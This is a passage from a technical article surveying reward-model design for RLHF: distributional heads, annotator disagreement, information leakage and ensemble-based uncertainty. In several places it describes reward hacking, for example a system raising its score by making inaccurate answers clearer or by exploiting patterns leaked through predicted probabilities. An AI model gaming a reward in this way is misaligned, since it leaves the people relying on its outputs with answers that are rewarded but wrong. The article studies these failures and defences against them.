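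With several questions, prediction errors can also shift weight to the wrong question. Suppose reviewers' overall rating depends only on accuracy, with a weight of 1. Accuracy and clarity vary equally across responses and have a correlation of 0.5. The predictor estimates clarity exactly, but its errors on accuracy have the same variance as accuracy itself. The best linear fit gives accuracy a weight of 0.43 and clarity a weight of 0.29. Clarity helps predict the overall rating on ordinary responses because it is correlated with accuracy, but a system trained on this score could raise its score by making inaccurate responses clearer.

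### Information hidden in exact probabilities

An f fitted to predictions can also use information in them that is unrelated to the questions, a problem called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with images of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5, then trained a network to predict whether each remaining image was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The correct answer to both questions was always no. They then froze that network and trained a second one to decide whether the digit was odd or even from the first network's two predicted probabilities.

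The real answers contain no information about whether a digit is odd, and half the digits were odd, so the second network's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A predicted probability depends on how close an image lies to the first network's boundary between yes and no. A digit that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability than one that looks nothing like it, and the second network used those differences.

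Leakage can be stronger if both steps train together. In another experiment, the correct label depended on three features, but Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model labels for only two. A network that used the true values of those two features had a 0.875 chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The jointly trained model had a 0.999 chance, because it had encoded information about the third feature in its predictions for the other two.

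In a two-step score, leakage weakens the rule that f can use only the answers to the questions someone chose to ask. A safety prediction of 0.31 instead of 0.29 might reflect the response's length or tone, and f could raise the score for that reason. Someone reading the predicted answers would not see why the score changed.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful, because lists of questions are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them may be inaccurate. He also argues that human corrections can still work if the second step is trained to perform well when people supply all the real answers. He accepts that leakage may let a model rely on accidental patterns but treats this as a general problem with neural networks. This problem is more serious for a score that a system will optimise, since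 the system can learn to produce those patterns.

Rounding the predictions limits leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that replacing probabilities with yes/no answers brought accuracy back to about 50% on data where the real answers were uninformative. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even yes/no answers can leak if there are enough questions. Rounding also discards useful detail. In Wang and colleagues' test, rounding GPT-4o's mean rating to a whole number reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 85.2%.

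### The case for point predictions

Point predictions reduce leakage because they give f fewer numbers. For nine questions with four possible answers each, f receives nine means instead of 27 free probabilities. Some leakage can remain. For a yes/no question, the mean and the full distribution are the same number, and the two probabilities in the digit experiment were enough to leak information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found about twice as much leakage about the final label in a model that represents concepts probabilistically as in a plain concept bottleneck model, but that result comes from a single training run, and the two designs differ in other ways.

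Fewer inputs also mean fewer weights to estimate. Go and colleagues fitted two copies of their 14-weight compositional model to separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used one copy to choose the best of up to 256 responses. The two copies' scores for the chosen responses stayed much closer together than those of two standard reward models. But both copies used the same language model's ratings, so their agreement doesn't show that the ratings were right. Go and colleagues also compared their model with a one-step reward model, not with a version of the compositional model that received full distributions.

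Wang and colleagues tested more directly what the rest of the distribution adds to the mean, although they used one overall rating instead of several answers. On RewardBench, comparing only the means of GPT-4o's two rating distributions gave 88.0% accuracy. Comparing the distributions at every quantile gave 87.9%, and subtracting a measure of downside risk from each mean gave 88.4%. These pairs have one correct winner, so they provide little evidence about contested responses. But the mean alone also performed comparatively well on MT-Bench, where the target was the average of several people's votes. Its mean squared error was 0.097, compared with 0.096 for the risk adjustment and 0.118 for the quantile comparison.

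A developer can still train the predictor on full distributions and give f only the means. Hashemi and colleagues found in pilot experiments that this slightly outperformed predicting the mean directly.

Thresholds and vetoes don't always require a full distribution. If a rule depends on what share of reviewers would answer 1 on safety, the developer can add the question "Would this reviewer answer 1 on safety?" The mean answer is that share. The developer can also ask whether the reviewer objects to both safety and accuracy. If the score is linear in these new answers, point predictions are enough again. This works only when the developer knows in advance which thresholds and combinations matter.

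## Models that predict a distribution of answers

If the score depends on more than the mean answer, the predictor needs a distributional head: an output layer that gives a distribution of answers or scores instead of one number. The main designs differ in the shapes they can represent, the ratings they need for training, and the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. Response B, with its five 1s and five 5s, shows how they differ:

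| Design | Best possible output for response B |
|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Mean 3, variance 4, with a single peak at 3 |
| A probability for each rating | 50% for a rating of 1, 50% for a rating of 5 |
| 19 quantiles | Nine at 1, nine at 5, and a median anywhere between |
| Samples from a diffusion model | About half near 1 and half near 5 |
| One prediction per reviewer | Five 1s and five 5s, if the model can tell the reviewers apart |

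### Mean and variance

The simplest distributional head outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and usually treats the answers as normally distributed. For each answer a, the standard loss is

log σ + (a − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term penalises answers far from the mean, but less heavily when the variance is large. The first term stops the variance from growing without limit. Over many answers, the best fit is the true mean and variance, so for B, μ = 3 and σ² = 4. The expected value of a quadratic scoring rule such as −(5 − a)² depends only on these two numbers.

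However, a normal curve has the wrong shape for B. Its only peak is at the mean, so it makes 3 the most likely answer, although nobody chose 3. About 32% of the curve lies below 1 or above 5, where there are no ratings. If a developer counts everything below 1.5 as a 1, the predicted share of 1s is 23%, less than half the true share, so a veto that depends on 1s would fire too rarely.

### A probability for each rating

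A second kind of head predicts a probability for each possible rating. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the head gave to the rating a reviewer chose. This average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true shares of reviewers who choose each rating. *ORCA* (2025) applies this loss to repeated ratings of the same answer. Its model predicts 1-to-5 ratings of whether answers about audio recordings are correct. *ORCA* also describes a simpler head that predicts only the mean, with no variance.

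A probability for each rating can represent B exactly, along with any other split on a fixed scale. But cross-entropy ignores the order of the ratings. If every reviewer answers 5, a forecast of half 5s and half 4s gets the same loss as a forecast of half 5s and half 1s, even though the first is much closer to the truth. Earth mover's distance corrects this by measuring how far probability has to move along the scale, on average, to turn the forecast into the real answers. The distance is 0.5 points for the forecast with 4s and 2 points for the forecast with 1s. Cumulative cross-entropy also accounts for order, by turning a five-point scale into four yes/no questions about whether the rating is above 1, 2, 3 and 4. For B, the correct forecast for all four is 50%.

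Earth mover's distance works badly with only one rating per output. If 60% of reviewers answer 1 and 40% answer 5, the forecast with the smallest average distance from single ratings puts 100% on 1, which hides the split. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the forecast matches the 60/40 split.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) compared these losses on online comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hate or toxicity. The average number of ratings per comment ranged from about 4 to 11 across the datasets. The rank correlation between the predicted variance and the variance of the real ratings was about 0.38 for offensiveness, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.30 for toxicity, and the choice of loss changed it by only about 0.02. Predicting the variance directly worked about as well. A model that predicted only the share of ratings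 in the upper part of the scale did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.34, 0.44 and 0.29.

Every model underestimated the sharpest splits. Zhang and Çöltekin measured these with an opposition index:

2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)

Response B scores 1, the maximum, and response A scores 0. A head that can represent a distribution like B's may still fail to predict it. For comments with a true index near 1, the predicted index was only about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest three reasons: such comments are rare in the training data, a few unusual ratings can make a small panel look more divided than the population, and some splits depend on who the annotators were rather than on the text.

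The meaning of the probabilities also depends on the training data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learns a probability for each rating from pairwise comparisons. Training shifts probability towards higher ratings for preferred responses and towards lower ratings for rejected ones. The paper interprets a wide distribution as low confidence and several peaks as disagreement. But comparisons alone cannot determine how much reviewers disagree, so neither interpretation is reliable without other labels. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes the probabilities predicted by its model for scoring generated images as the model's uncertainty among neighbouring scores, not as the observed split among annotators.

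### Quantiles

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the answers fall. The quantile reward model (QRM), which Dorka (2024) introduced in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and truthfulness. To fit the quantile at level τ, the loss for an answer a and a prediction q is

τ(a − q) if a ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − a) if a < q

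For the 25% quantile, predicting too high adds three times as much loss as predicting too low by the same amount, so the loss is lowest at the value with a quarter of the answers below it. For B, the best prediction is 1 at every quantile level below 50% and 5 at every level above. At 50%, all values from 1 to 5 have the same loss, so the choice of median is arbitrary.

QRM comes close to the two-step design. It first predicts ratings for separate attributes, and a learned gating network then combines them. The network reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight g, with the weights adding up to one. The combined quantile at each level is

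Q(τ) = g1 Q1(τ) + ... + gM QM(τ)

This formula adds quantiles level by level, which assumes that the reviewers who give low scores on one criterion also give low scores on the others. When they don't, the formula can exaggerate disagreement. Suppose safety and accuracy have equal weights, and half the reviewers give a 1 and half give a 5 on each. The combined quantiles are then also split between 1 and 5, which is correct if the same reviewers object to both. But if one half objects to safety and the other half to accuracy, every reviewer's weighted average is 3, so the combined score should have no spread.

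Dorka trained the gating network on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, using only the mean of the combined distribution. For a given prompt, that mean is a weighted sum of the attribute means, so the rest of the distribution affects neither the weights nor the ranking. On RewardBench, QRM scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that makes one prediction per attribute. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting labels better, but the gain is small, and he did not train on raw, conflicting annotations of the same response, which he left for future work. QRM's quantiles therefore show how scores vary among responses with similar features, which may not match how reviewers would disagree about one response.

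Dorka also trained a language model with a reward that uses the whole distribution. The reward is the average of −exp(−λr) over the predicted quantiles r, which penalises low values heavily. With λ = 1 on the five-point scale, response A gets −0.05 and response B gets −0.19. Compared with training on the mean, training on this reward raised the 5% to 25% quantiles of the final responses and left their mean reward about the same. But QRM supplied both the training reward and the measurement, so the experiment doesn't show that people would rate fewer responses very poor.

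### Samples from a diffusion model

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) argues that all these heads restrict the distributions a model can give. A normal curve has only one peak, and probabilities for fixed ratings are only as fine as the rating scale. Predicted quantiles can cross, with the 40% quantile above the 50% quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. The paper instead uses diffusion, a method best known from image generators, to sample from a distribution without a formula for its shape.

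During training, the researchers mix each human score with random noise ε:

noisy score = √c × score + √(1 − c) × ε

The number c ranges from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The head takes the noisy score, the noise level and a language model's representation of the prompt and response. It learns to predict the noise, ε, using squared error as the loss. To draw a sample, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over ten steps.

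Training with squared error usually makes a model predict an average, which for B would be 3. In diffusion, the best guess is near 3 only in the early steps, when the noise hides almost everything about the original score. As the noise falls over later steps, the value moves to either 1 or 5. Starting again from fresh noise gives another sample. Wang, He and colleagues draw 32 samples and normally use their mean as the score.

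A second version learns from comparisons. These contain no scores, so it is trained on artificial targets of 0.5 for the preferred response and −0.5 for the rejected one. The spread of its samples can therefore reflect how often similar responses won or lost, but it has no direct link to how far apart reviewers' ratings would be.

Across five reward-model benchmarks, the version trained on scores averaged 66.2, compared with 64.3 for the same language model with its original single-score head, 64.1 for a version of QRM and 62.3 for ArmoRM. Much more training data makes a larger difference than the choice of head. Skywork-Reward-V2, a single-score model of similar size trained on far more data, averaged 76.9. When three of the models were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, the diffusion model produced the best results, with 74.8 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench against 73.6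 for the original single-score model.

Wang, He and colleagues tested the distributions themselves by comparing the samples with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot responses. About 24% of the responses had both low and high helpfulness ratings. The baseline in the table below gives every response the same forecast, the overall share of each rating in the data. Lower numbers are better.

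| | Earth mover's distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness: baseline | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness: diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness: baseline | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model did better than a forecast that ignores the response on every measure for helpfulness. For correctness, it did worse on two of the three measures, Jensen-Shannon divergence and L1 distance, which compare the share of each rating separately and ignore the order of the scale. The model therefore put probability closer to the right part of the correctness scale but predicted the shares of individual ratings slightly less accurately.

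The other baselines were a single normal curve for all responses and a point prediction. Neither predicts a separate distribution for each response, so the test doesn't show that diffusion beats simply predicting a probability for each rating. On a five-point scale, a diffusion head's extra flexibility adds little, because five probabilities can already describe any split.

The samples were also an unreliable sign of divided opinion. They fell into separate parts of the scale for 63% of the responses that had both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most one point.

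The distributions were more useful for deciding when not to choose between two responses. The method counted how often a sample for one response exceeded a sample for the other, and treated results near 50% as uncertain. After the least certain 30% of cases were rejected, accuracy on the rest was higher than accuracy on all cases by 4.6 to 7.3 points on the benchmark RMB, and by 2.8 points on average across five tasks with checkable answers. Rejecting the cases with the closest mean scores, which a single-score model can also do, might achieve much of the same gain.

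The spread added little when the system had to choose in every case. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean before best-of-n selection improved accuracy by 0.06 to 0.38 points for n from 2 to 32.

### A prediction for each reviewer

A model can also predict each reviewer's answer and count the results, instead of predicting shares directly. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) did this with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. The model combines a language model's representation of the comment with learned representations of the annotator and the annotator's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation. A network designed for recommendation systems then predicts that annotator's rating, with squared error as the loss. The task resembles predicting how much a subscriber will like a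 film that nobody has rated yet.

On new comments, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points. The average error was 0.90 for a model that made one prediction per comment and 0.81 for a version given only the annotators' groups, so most of the improvement came from modeling individual rating habits. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

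Gordon and colleagues also tested predictions of a panel's average rating, using 550 comments with ten ratings each. The error was 0.27 points when they predicted each rater's score and averaged the ten predictions, compared with 0.41 for the model that makes one prediction per comment. They attribute this gain to the small panels, where the average depends strongly on who each rater is. With a large random panel, individual habits would mostly cancel out and the gain should shrink.

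A developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for example by giving six of twelve seats to women. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages. In a study, juries designed by content moderators changed 14% of the classifications. The jury's verdict is still one number, which for B would be about 3. But the separate predictions remain available, so a developer could apply a threshold or veto to each before averaging.

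When a score combines answers to several questions, a model with this design could predict all of one reviewer's answers, apply f to them, and then average over reviewers. That would show whether the same people object on both safety and accuracy, which separate distributions can't do. Gordon and colleagues predicted only one rating per person, so their results don't test this.

This method can miss disagreement because a model trained with squared error predicts each reviewer's expected answer given the available data. If nothing in the data distinguishes the five reviewers who rate B as 1 from the five who rate it as 5, the model predicts 3 for all ten. The spread of the predictions therefore reflects only the disagreement that the model can link to particular reviewers. The method also needs past ratings from each reviewer (at least 20 in this dataset), and for a new reviewer it can use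 only group membership.

### Whether reward models detect diverging preferences

Heads that can represent disagreement are useful only if they give wide distributions to the outputs that divide reviewers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual annotations behind two datasets of chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four annotators compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they all saw a tie or only a slight difference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

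The researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Length was the most common cause, at 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53. Other causes were formatting (20% and 32%, respectively), prompts with more than one reasonable reading (20% and 22%), aesthetic taste (14% and 22%), and mistakes in the responses (14% and 24%). Disputes over refusals were common only in MultiPref. A pair could have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs.

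Most of this disagreement is thus unlike careless answers, which a developer would want to average away, but the usual training methods treat both the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. A system trained on such scores would learn one side's preference almost as strongly as a unanimous one.

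The researchers then proposed a mean-variance model with a new loss. It treats the difference between two responses' rewards as normally distributed, with mean μA − μB and variance

σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

where ρ allows for annotators who judge similar responses similarly. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training matches the resulting probabilities to the share of annotators who gave each answer. If the mean difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 23% significant preferences in each direction.

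Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier loss for mean-variance models uses only which response won, so it has the same limits as plain comparisons. The new loss also uses ties and preference strength, which carry information about the spread.

Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. Accuracy measures how often the model gave a higher reward to the response an annotator preferred. AUROC, which measures detection, is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with strongly diverging preferences gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair without them, so guessing gives 0.5. For single-score models, they treated a small gap between the two rewards as a sign of disagreement. For the rating classifier, they multiplied the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5, which gives 0.25 for response B and 0 for response A.

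| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probability for each rating | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

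All the single-score models, including two public ones with 27 and 70 billion parameters, had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, no better than chance. The 70-billion-parameter model, at 0.40, gave contested pairs larger score gaps than other pairs more often than not. Training on every annotator's label instead of an aggregate made almost no difference, because a single score per response can't represent disagreement between annotators.

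The new mean-variance model detected disagreement better without losing accuracy. The rating classifier detected it best, but was about two points less accurate than the Bradley-Terry models. Its AUROC of 0.648 means that it still ranks an uncontested pair above a contested one in about a third of comparisons. Small panels explain some of these errors, because they can hide disagreement.

Imperfect detection can still pick out extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real users' requests, and read the 50 it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was between complying and refusing, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. In 8, the request was unclear.

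### Language models as predictors of disagreement

Repeated human ratings are expensive, so a developer may prefer to ask a general language model how reviewers would answer. To get a distribution, the developer can either ask the model what share of reviewers would give each answer, or sample many answers from it and count them.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared asking a model what share of annotators would choose each label with sampling ten answers from it. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot responses from HelpSteer2. They tried 60 combinations of model and prompt, with models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. The stated shares tracked the variance of human labels better than the sampled answers did in 95% of comparisons. Sampling usually predicted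 the majority answer better, so a method that does well on majority labels may be a poor choice for measuring disagreement.

Asking ordinary chat models to think step by step usually improved their forecasts, but models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did better than comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons on highly contested items. In a sample of outputs that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning models' answers were mostly based on the assumption that every annotator would apply the guidelines in the same way. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and related smaller models from early 2025, so the result may not hold for current models.

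For chatbot preferences, the task closest to reviewing outputs, the best correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.23. Two small models fine-tuned on human labels reached only 0.00 and 0.02. On hate speech, however, fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted model. Fine-tuning also gave the best correlations on all three emotion tasks.

On HelpSteer2's most contested pairs, the fine-tuned models' predicted shares were off by about 0.1 on average, against 0.18 for the best prompted model. A small error on these pairs is weak evidence that a model can tell which responses divide people, because Ni and colleagues chose the pairs so that at least a third of annotators took the minority side. Always forecasting 50% would therefore never be off by more than 0.17.

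In larger tests using surveys, models matched the distribution of human answers more closely when asked for the whole distribution than when asked for single answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' answers with human answers to the US General Social Survey. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.011 to 0.023 when researchers asked for the whole distribution, and 0.056 to 0.090 when they asked for single answers. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) used political questions, and found that asking for the distribution came closer to the human answers than simulating individuals in 77% of 1,680 cases. The spread was slightly too wide on average when models gave the distribution, and consistently too narrow when they simulated individuals.

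*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that simulated people gave a narrower range of answers and used fewer rating categories than real people, even when the language model was given rich personas. On 28 outcomes from one dataset, the model gave the same answer for every participant. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of shopping choices, several models predicted well which combinations of brand and promotion people would favour. But none matched the human distribution of quantities people would buy as closely as a baseline that ignored the promotions and reused the overall distribution of answers.

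Part of the narrowing comes from the task. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that the variance of predicted survey answers was 0.67 to 0.85 times that of the real answers for language models, and 0.72 times for a random forest, a standard statistical method trained on survey data. A predictor with little information about each person does best by staying near the average, so its predictions vary less than people's real answers. The same effect would narrow the spread of predictions in jury learning.

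Different language models also make similar mistakes. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a study of emotional norms in different cultures, models concentrated their ratings on a few points of a six-point scale, while people used the scale more evenly. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 on average with one another but only 0.47 with people's. Combining several language models may therefore restore little of the human variation that a single model misses.

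Calibration can correct a spread that is too narrow or too wide on average, and *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) proposes methods for doing this with emotion ratings. Widening all forecasts by the same factor does not change their order, so correcting a model that ranks unanimous and divided outputs in the wrong order requires training on human answers. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes one such method. It fine-tunes language models to state the share of people who would prefer each of two responses, and rewards forecasts that match the human split. The paper notes that the resulting confidence describes disagreement among people. Expressing how unsure the model is about that share would require a second distribution, over the possible values of the share.

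## Ensemble spread and other measures of predictor uncertainty

A predicted distribution describes how reviewers differ, but not how far to trust the prediction. To measure predictor uncertainty, a developer can train several predictors and compare their predictions, or use a single predictor to calculate how unusual an output is. A third method, conformal prediction, uses a predictor's past errors to set an interval around each new prediction.

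A good measure of predictor uncertainty should be calibrated on familiar data, meaning that it matches the size of the predictor's actual errors, and should rise on unfamiliar data. A measure can have either property without the other. A fixed margin of 1.2 points around every prediction might cover 90% of reviewers' answers on ordinary outputs, but it stays the same when the outputs change. A measure in arbitrary units can rise as outputs become less familiar without showing how large the errors are. Reward hacking mostly involves unfamiliar outputs, so good calibration on ordinary ones is weak evidence that a measure will help against it.

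### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of predictors trained for the same task with some random variation. The mean of their outputs is the prediction, and the variance or standard deviation (the ensemble spread) measures predictor uncertainty. The predictors should agree where the training data determine the answer. Elsewhere, the random variation affects how each one generalizes, so their outputs can differ.

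In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same short answer about who created Superman. The paper attributes such variation partly to the small size of preference datasets and partly to randomness in short training runs.

The random seed for fine-tuning changes details such as the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the output layer. A different pretraining seed changes the whole underlying language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed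 more than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, but repeating pretraining is too expensive for most developers.

Ensemble members can also be trained on different data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trains three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random from the dataset and can include the same example more than once. A sample as large as the original dataset contains about 63% of the original examples, so each member misses a different third or so.

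Ensembles that need less compute share most of one model. *RewardUQ* tests eight adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a language model, and 20 small output heads that all take input from the same frozen model. It also tests dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's internal features, so that 20 random patterns give 20 scores. Heads on a shared model can end up too similar, so their training loss includes a penalty for moving far from their random starting weights. The shared part still adds nothing to the spread. If the frozen model represents a false answer the same way as a true one, all 20 heads receive the same misleading input.

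In a two-step system, each member predicts the answers to all the questions, and the developer can apply f to each member's answers separately. The spread of the resulting scores reflects how the members' errors combine. Suppose f adds two answers, and each answer has a standard deviation of 0.5 across members. The score's standard deviation is 1 if members that overestimate one answer overestimate the other by the same amount, 0.71 if the errors are unrelated, and zero if they cancel. If f received only a separate spread for each answer, these three cases would look the same. Neither method measures uncertainty about f itself, since that would require an ensemble of scoring functions.

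### Putting scores on a common scale

The members of an ensemble must use the same scale, but Bradley-Terry scores can shift by an arbitrary constant. Each comparison involves only one prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt as well as from member to member. In this example, members 1 and 2 prefer response Y by one point, and member 3 prefers response X by three:

| | X, raw | Y, raw | X, centred | Y, centred |
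|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 11 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Member 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Median | 6 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 5.33 | 5 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Standard deviation | 5.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Centring subtracts the average of a member's two scores from each of them. This reverses the ranking of the two responses under both the minimum and the median. In the raw scores, both minimums come from member 2, whose scale happens to start lowest, so the other two members have no influence on the minimum. Most of the raw standard deviation also comes from the arbitrary constants in the members' scores. X's mean score is a third of a point higher with or without centring, because the constants shift both responses' means equally.

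Eisenstein and colleagues fix the scale during training by adding a small penalty to the loss:

η × (score of preferred response + score of rejected response)²

This penalty pulls the two scores in each training pair towards values that sum to zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles of heads and adapters, and notes that practitioners often overlook the problem. The penalty applies only to training pairs, so the scales could still drift apart on an unusual prompt.

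Eisenstein and colleagues point out that models trained on separate labels for each response do not have this problem. If an answer predictor is trained on ratings from 1 to 5, the ratings fix its scale, which is an advantage of the two-step design. Several scoring functions fitted to comparisons can still each shift by a constant. But a function whose only input is the predicted answers cannot use a different constant for each prompt, so subtracting its score for one fixed set of answers corrects the shift.

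### The precision of a small ensemble

A few members give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the members' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of

√(2 / (K − 1))

where K is the number of members. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use this formula to show that the error is about 71% for five members. It is 100% for three members, 47% for ten and 32% for 20, and getting it down to 10% takes 201.

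A five-member ensemble's variance estimate is less than half the true variance 26% of the time and more than double it 9% of the time. Two responses with the same true uncertainty can therefore get very different estimates. If a system samples many responses and prefers those with a small spread, it will tend to pick some whose spread is small only by chance.

Adding members to an ensemble makes the estimate more precise but does not reveal errors that all the members share, because the spread measures only the part of each member's error that is independent of the others. For example, if every member overrates long answers by two points, the spread is the same as if none did.

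### Uncertainty from the last layer

A single model can also provide a measure of uncertainty. Most reward models turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, z, called an embedding, and multiply each number by a learned weight to get the score:

r = θ1 z1 + ... + θd zd

The Bayesian method in *RewardUQ* keeps the language model fixed and asks which other weights θ would also fit the data. It starts by assuming that each weight is drawn from a normal distribution around zero. It then finds the best-fitting weights and approximates the range of plausible weights with another normal distribution around them. The width of that distribution depends on the matrix

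H = λI + sum over training pairs of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the starting assumption counts. The uncertainty of a new response's score is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Suppose the embedding has two features, λ = 1, and there are 99 training pairs. The two responses in each pair differ by one unit on the first feature and are equal on the second, so H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with one unit of the first feature has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, while one unit of the second gives an uncertainty of 1. Ten units of the first feature also give an uncertainty of 1, because a small error in the weight changes the score more when the response is extreme.

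The full formula gives more weight to pairs with similar scores. *RewardUQ* leaves these weights out to save computation, so with the language model fixed, u depends on where the training responses lie and not on which ones people preferred. If reviewers contradicted one another on a familiar kind of response, u would still be small. So u is closer to a measure of unfamiliarity than of error or disagreement.

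The common-scale problem can also occur here. Features of the prompt are often similar in both embeddings of a pair, so they nearly cancel in z⁺ − z⁻ and the data barely constrain their weights. A response to an unusual prompt may then have a high u even if the model can easily distinguish good answers from bad ones. Computing u from the difference between two responses' embeddings, instead of from one response's embedding, removes most of this effect.

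The method needs only one pass through the language model and one matrix multiplication per response. But it measures unfamiliarity only from the embedding, so if a strange response has almost the same embedding as a normal one, u will be small.

### AdvPO

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of last-layer uncertainty under optimisation. Its formula is nearly the same, except that the matrix adds up the embeddings of all training responses separately instead of using differences, and the result is multiplied by a constant b. Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, this quantity plus a constant bounds the gap between the true and predicted rewards with high probability. In practice they chose b by trying several values, so the measure's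 absolute size has no tested meaning.

They tested whether the uncertainty measure rises during reward hacking. They used a 13-billion-parameter gold model to label the training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter proxy, and deliberately corrupted 30% of the labels. They then trained a language model on the proxy's score for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, to make reward hacking as severe as possible. On both conversations and summaries of Reddit posts, the uncertainty measure rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened.

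They compared it with an ensemble of three models with 3 billion parameters each, about the same total size as the proxy. On the summaries, the ensemble's spread did not rise steadily with the gap between the proxy and gold scores, and using five models did not help. A Gaussian process, which measures an output's similarity to individual training examples, also tracked the gap. But on the summaries its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, when the two scores still agreed.

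AdvPO, the training method built on this measure, searches the last-layer weights that fit the data for the one set that makes the system's responses look worst on average compared with a set of reference responses. It trains the system to do well under those weights and repeats the search as the system changes, instead of lowering each response's score by its own uncertainty. In the experiments, the references were the preferred responses in the dataset.

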